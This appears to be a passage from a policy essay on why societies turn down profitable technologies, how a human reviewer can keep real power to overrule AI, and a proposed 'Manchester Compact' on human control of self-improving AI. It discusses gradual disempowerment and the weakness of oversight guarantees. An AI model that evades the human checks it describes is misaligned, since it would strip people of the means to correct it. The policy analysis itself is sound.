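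Every refusal that held depended on people the authorities needed. Voters made abolition matter to politicians, and generals who disliked gas could advise against using it. If AI makes such people unnecessary, the past will be a poor guide to whether later refusals can survive. It is a better guide while governments still need workers and soldiers, which is a reason to set limits early.

### Technologies that societies turned down

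The research group AI Impacts collects cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back out of concern for others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if the feared harm would not directly affect the party that held back. The group had investigated three cases by October 2023, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what society gave up.

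| Technology | Estimated value given up | What stopped or slowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans and expensive safety rules |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives in the covid pandemic | Medical ethics and the boards that enforce it |

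Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might cost only $1–10 billion a year. Rick Korzekwa, who drew lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, thinks social norms are a major reason nobody has done it. An oil executive who paid for such a project, for example, would look like a villain.

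Korzekwa also points to the incentives of regulators, who take the blame when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Accidents such as Fukushima give opponents memorable examples for decades. Preventing use can slow a technology's development. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number built. The industry had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which made them still less attractive.

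These cases show that societies can turn down enormous benefits, including some that may have been well worth having. They are weaker evidence that anyone resists enormous profits. Avoiding some global warming might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no company could collect that money. Drug companies might not have earned much more from selling covid vaccines two months earlier. Korzekwa considers this gap between public benefit and private profit the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

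AI developers can charge directly for what they build, so they are more tempted to build it. Many researchers' careers also already depend on AI, whereas climate scientists discouraged work on geoengineering before much of it existed. It is easier to recognise a nuclear plant under construction than to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous AI or updating a search engine.

A partial refusal may also achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. Cancelling nine out of ten planned reactors avoids roughly nine tenths of the waste, but if nine out of ten developers refuse to build a dangerous AI, the tenth may still cause a catastrophe.

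### A human who can say no

Many rules require a human to take part in a decision, but a person can take part without being able to stop it. Reviewers often lack the time, information or authority to overrule a machine. Even an official who has all three cannot say no in practice unless the organisation has another way to do the work.

A hypothetical benefits agency has 200 adjudicators who each hear 500 claims a year, or 100,000 in total. It installs a machine to decide claims and keeps 20 adjudicators to sign the rulings. A few years later, an auditor finds that the machine wrongly rejects people with a rare illness. The agency has the legal right to switch it off, but the remaining staff can hear only 10,000 claims a year, so 90,000 people would join the queue each year until the agency had trained replacements. Its director will be under great pressure to keep using the faulty machine.

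*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar decline on a larger scale, in which people become less able to exercise judgement each time institutions bypass them. Eventually they lack the expertise and standing to challenge the machines, even though they still have their votes and formal authority.

The Pentagon could give up Claude because it had other models to use, but it may not have been able to manage without AI altogether.

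A society can give a decision to a machine without losing control of it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules. A town council can let a manager run its services as long as it can dismiss him. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that is wiser than people and shares their aims. The power to dismiss the manager is essential if the council has misjudged him, and keeping it does little harm if the council has judged him well.

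The benefits agency could keep this power by retaining 50 adjudicators, only a quarter of its old staff, to hear a random quarter of the claims without seeing the machine's rulings. The adjudicators would keep their skills, and the agency could compare their rulings with the machine's to look for mistakes. This seems a better use of their time than signing 100,000 rulings they have barely read. Competing firms would probably keep a similar reserve of staff only if a law required it of all of them.

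### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was particularly worried about AI that could improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact".

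*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

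The proposal rightly asks for people who can detect a problem and intervene, which is more useful than requiring someone to approve each decision. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to provide this. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which Britain's AI Security Institute said there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Taken literally, the first guardrail might therefore rule out building such systems for now, though the government has not said whether it would.

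Incident reports and independent checks would make breaches easier to see, which helps a refusal last if someone is willing to act on the breaches. But the announcement mentions no inspectorate, penalty or other means of enforcement. Experts who can examine only what a developer chooses to show them could miss the most serious problems.

The G20 is a promising place for an agreement because both the United States and China belong to it. But G20 declarations are not legally binding and require consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken the text, as Russia did in Geneva. China has already called for AI to remain "always under human control". If the compact goes no further than that, governments could sign it without changing anything.

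Members will also face strong pressure to break any serious limit on self-improving AI. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. A developer that stopped using such agents would lose a great deal of research while its rivals lost none.

Specialised AI for science and medicine could partly substitute for self-improving AI, as dazzling lasers did for blinding ones. If it provided most of the benefits that people want, they would lose much less by giving up self-improving AI. But it would not reassure a government that feared a rival's military lead. Restraint would mainly benefit the public, who are numerous but poorly organised. Some powerful companies might also support it, since several of their leaders have called for a slower pace that would apply to everyone.

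"Control" is also a much vaguer limit than "no gas". Governments could make it more specific by agreeing, for example, that no AI may begin training a more capable successor until a named person has approved the training. Inspectors with access to a developer's records could check for that approval, but they would find it harder to tell whether the person had understood the plan and felt free to reject it.

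Britain intends to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it also gives other countries less reason to believe that Britain would accept losses. Britain banned its own slave trade without waiting for other countries, and the ban mattered a great deal because Britain was then the leading slave-trading country. Today, most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

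The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. They could make the first guardrail enforceable if they specify how quickly a developer must be able to stop a system, who may give the order, and how outsiders will test that it stops.
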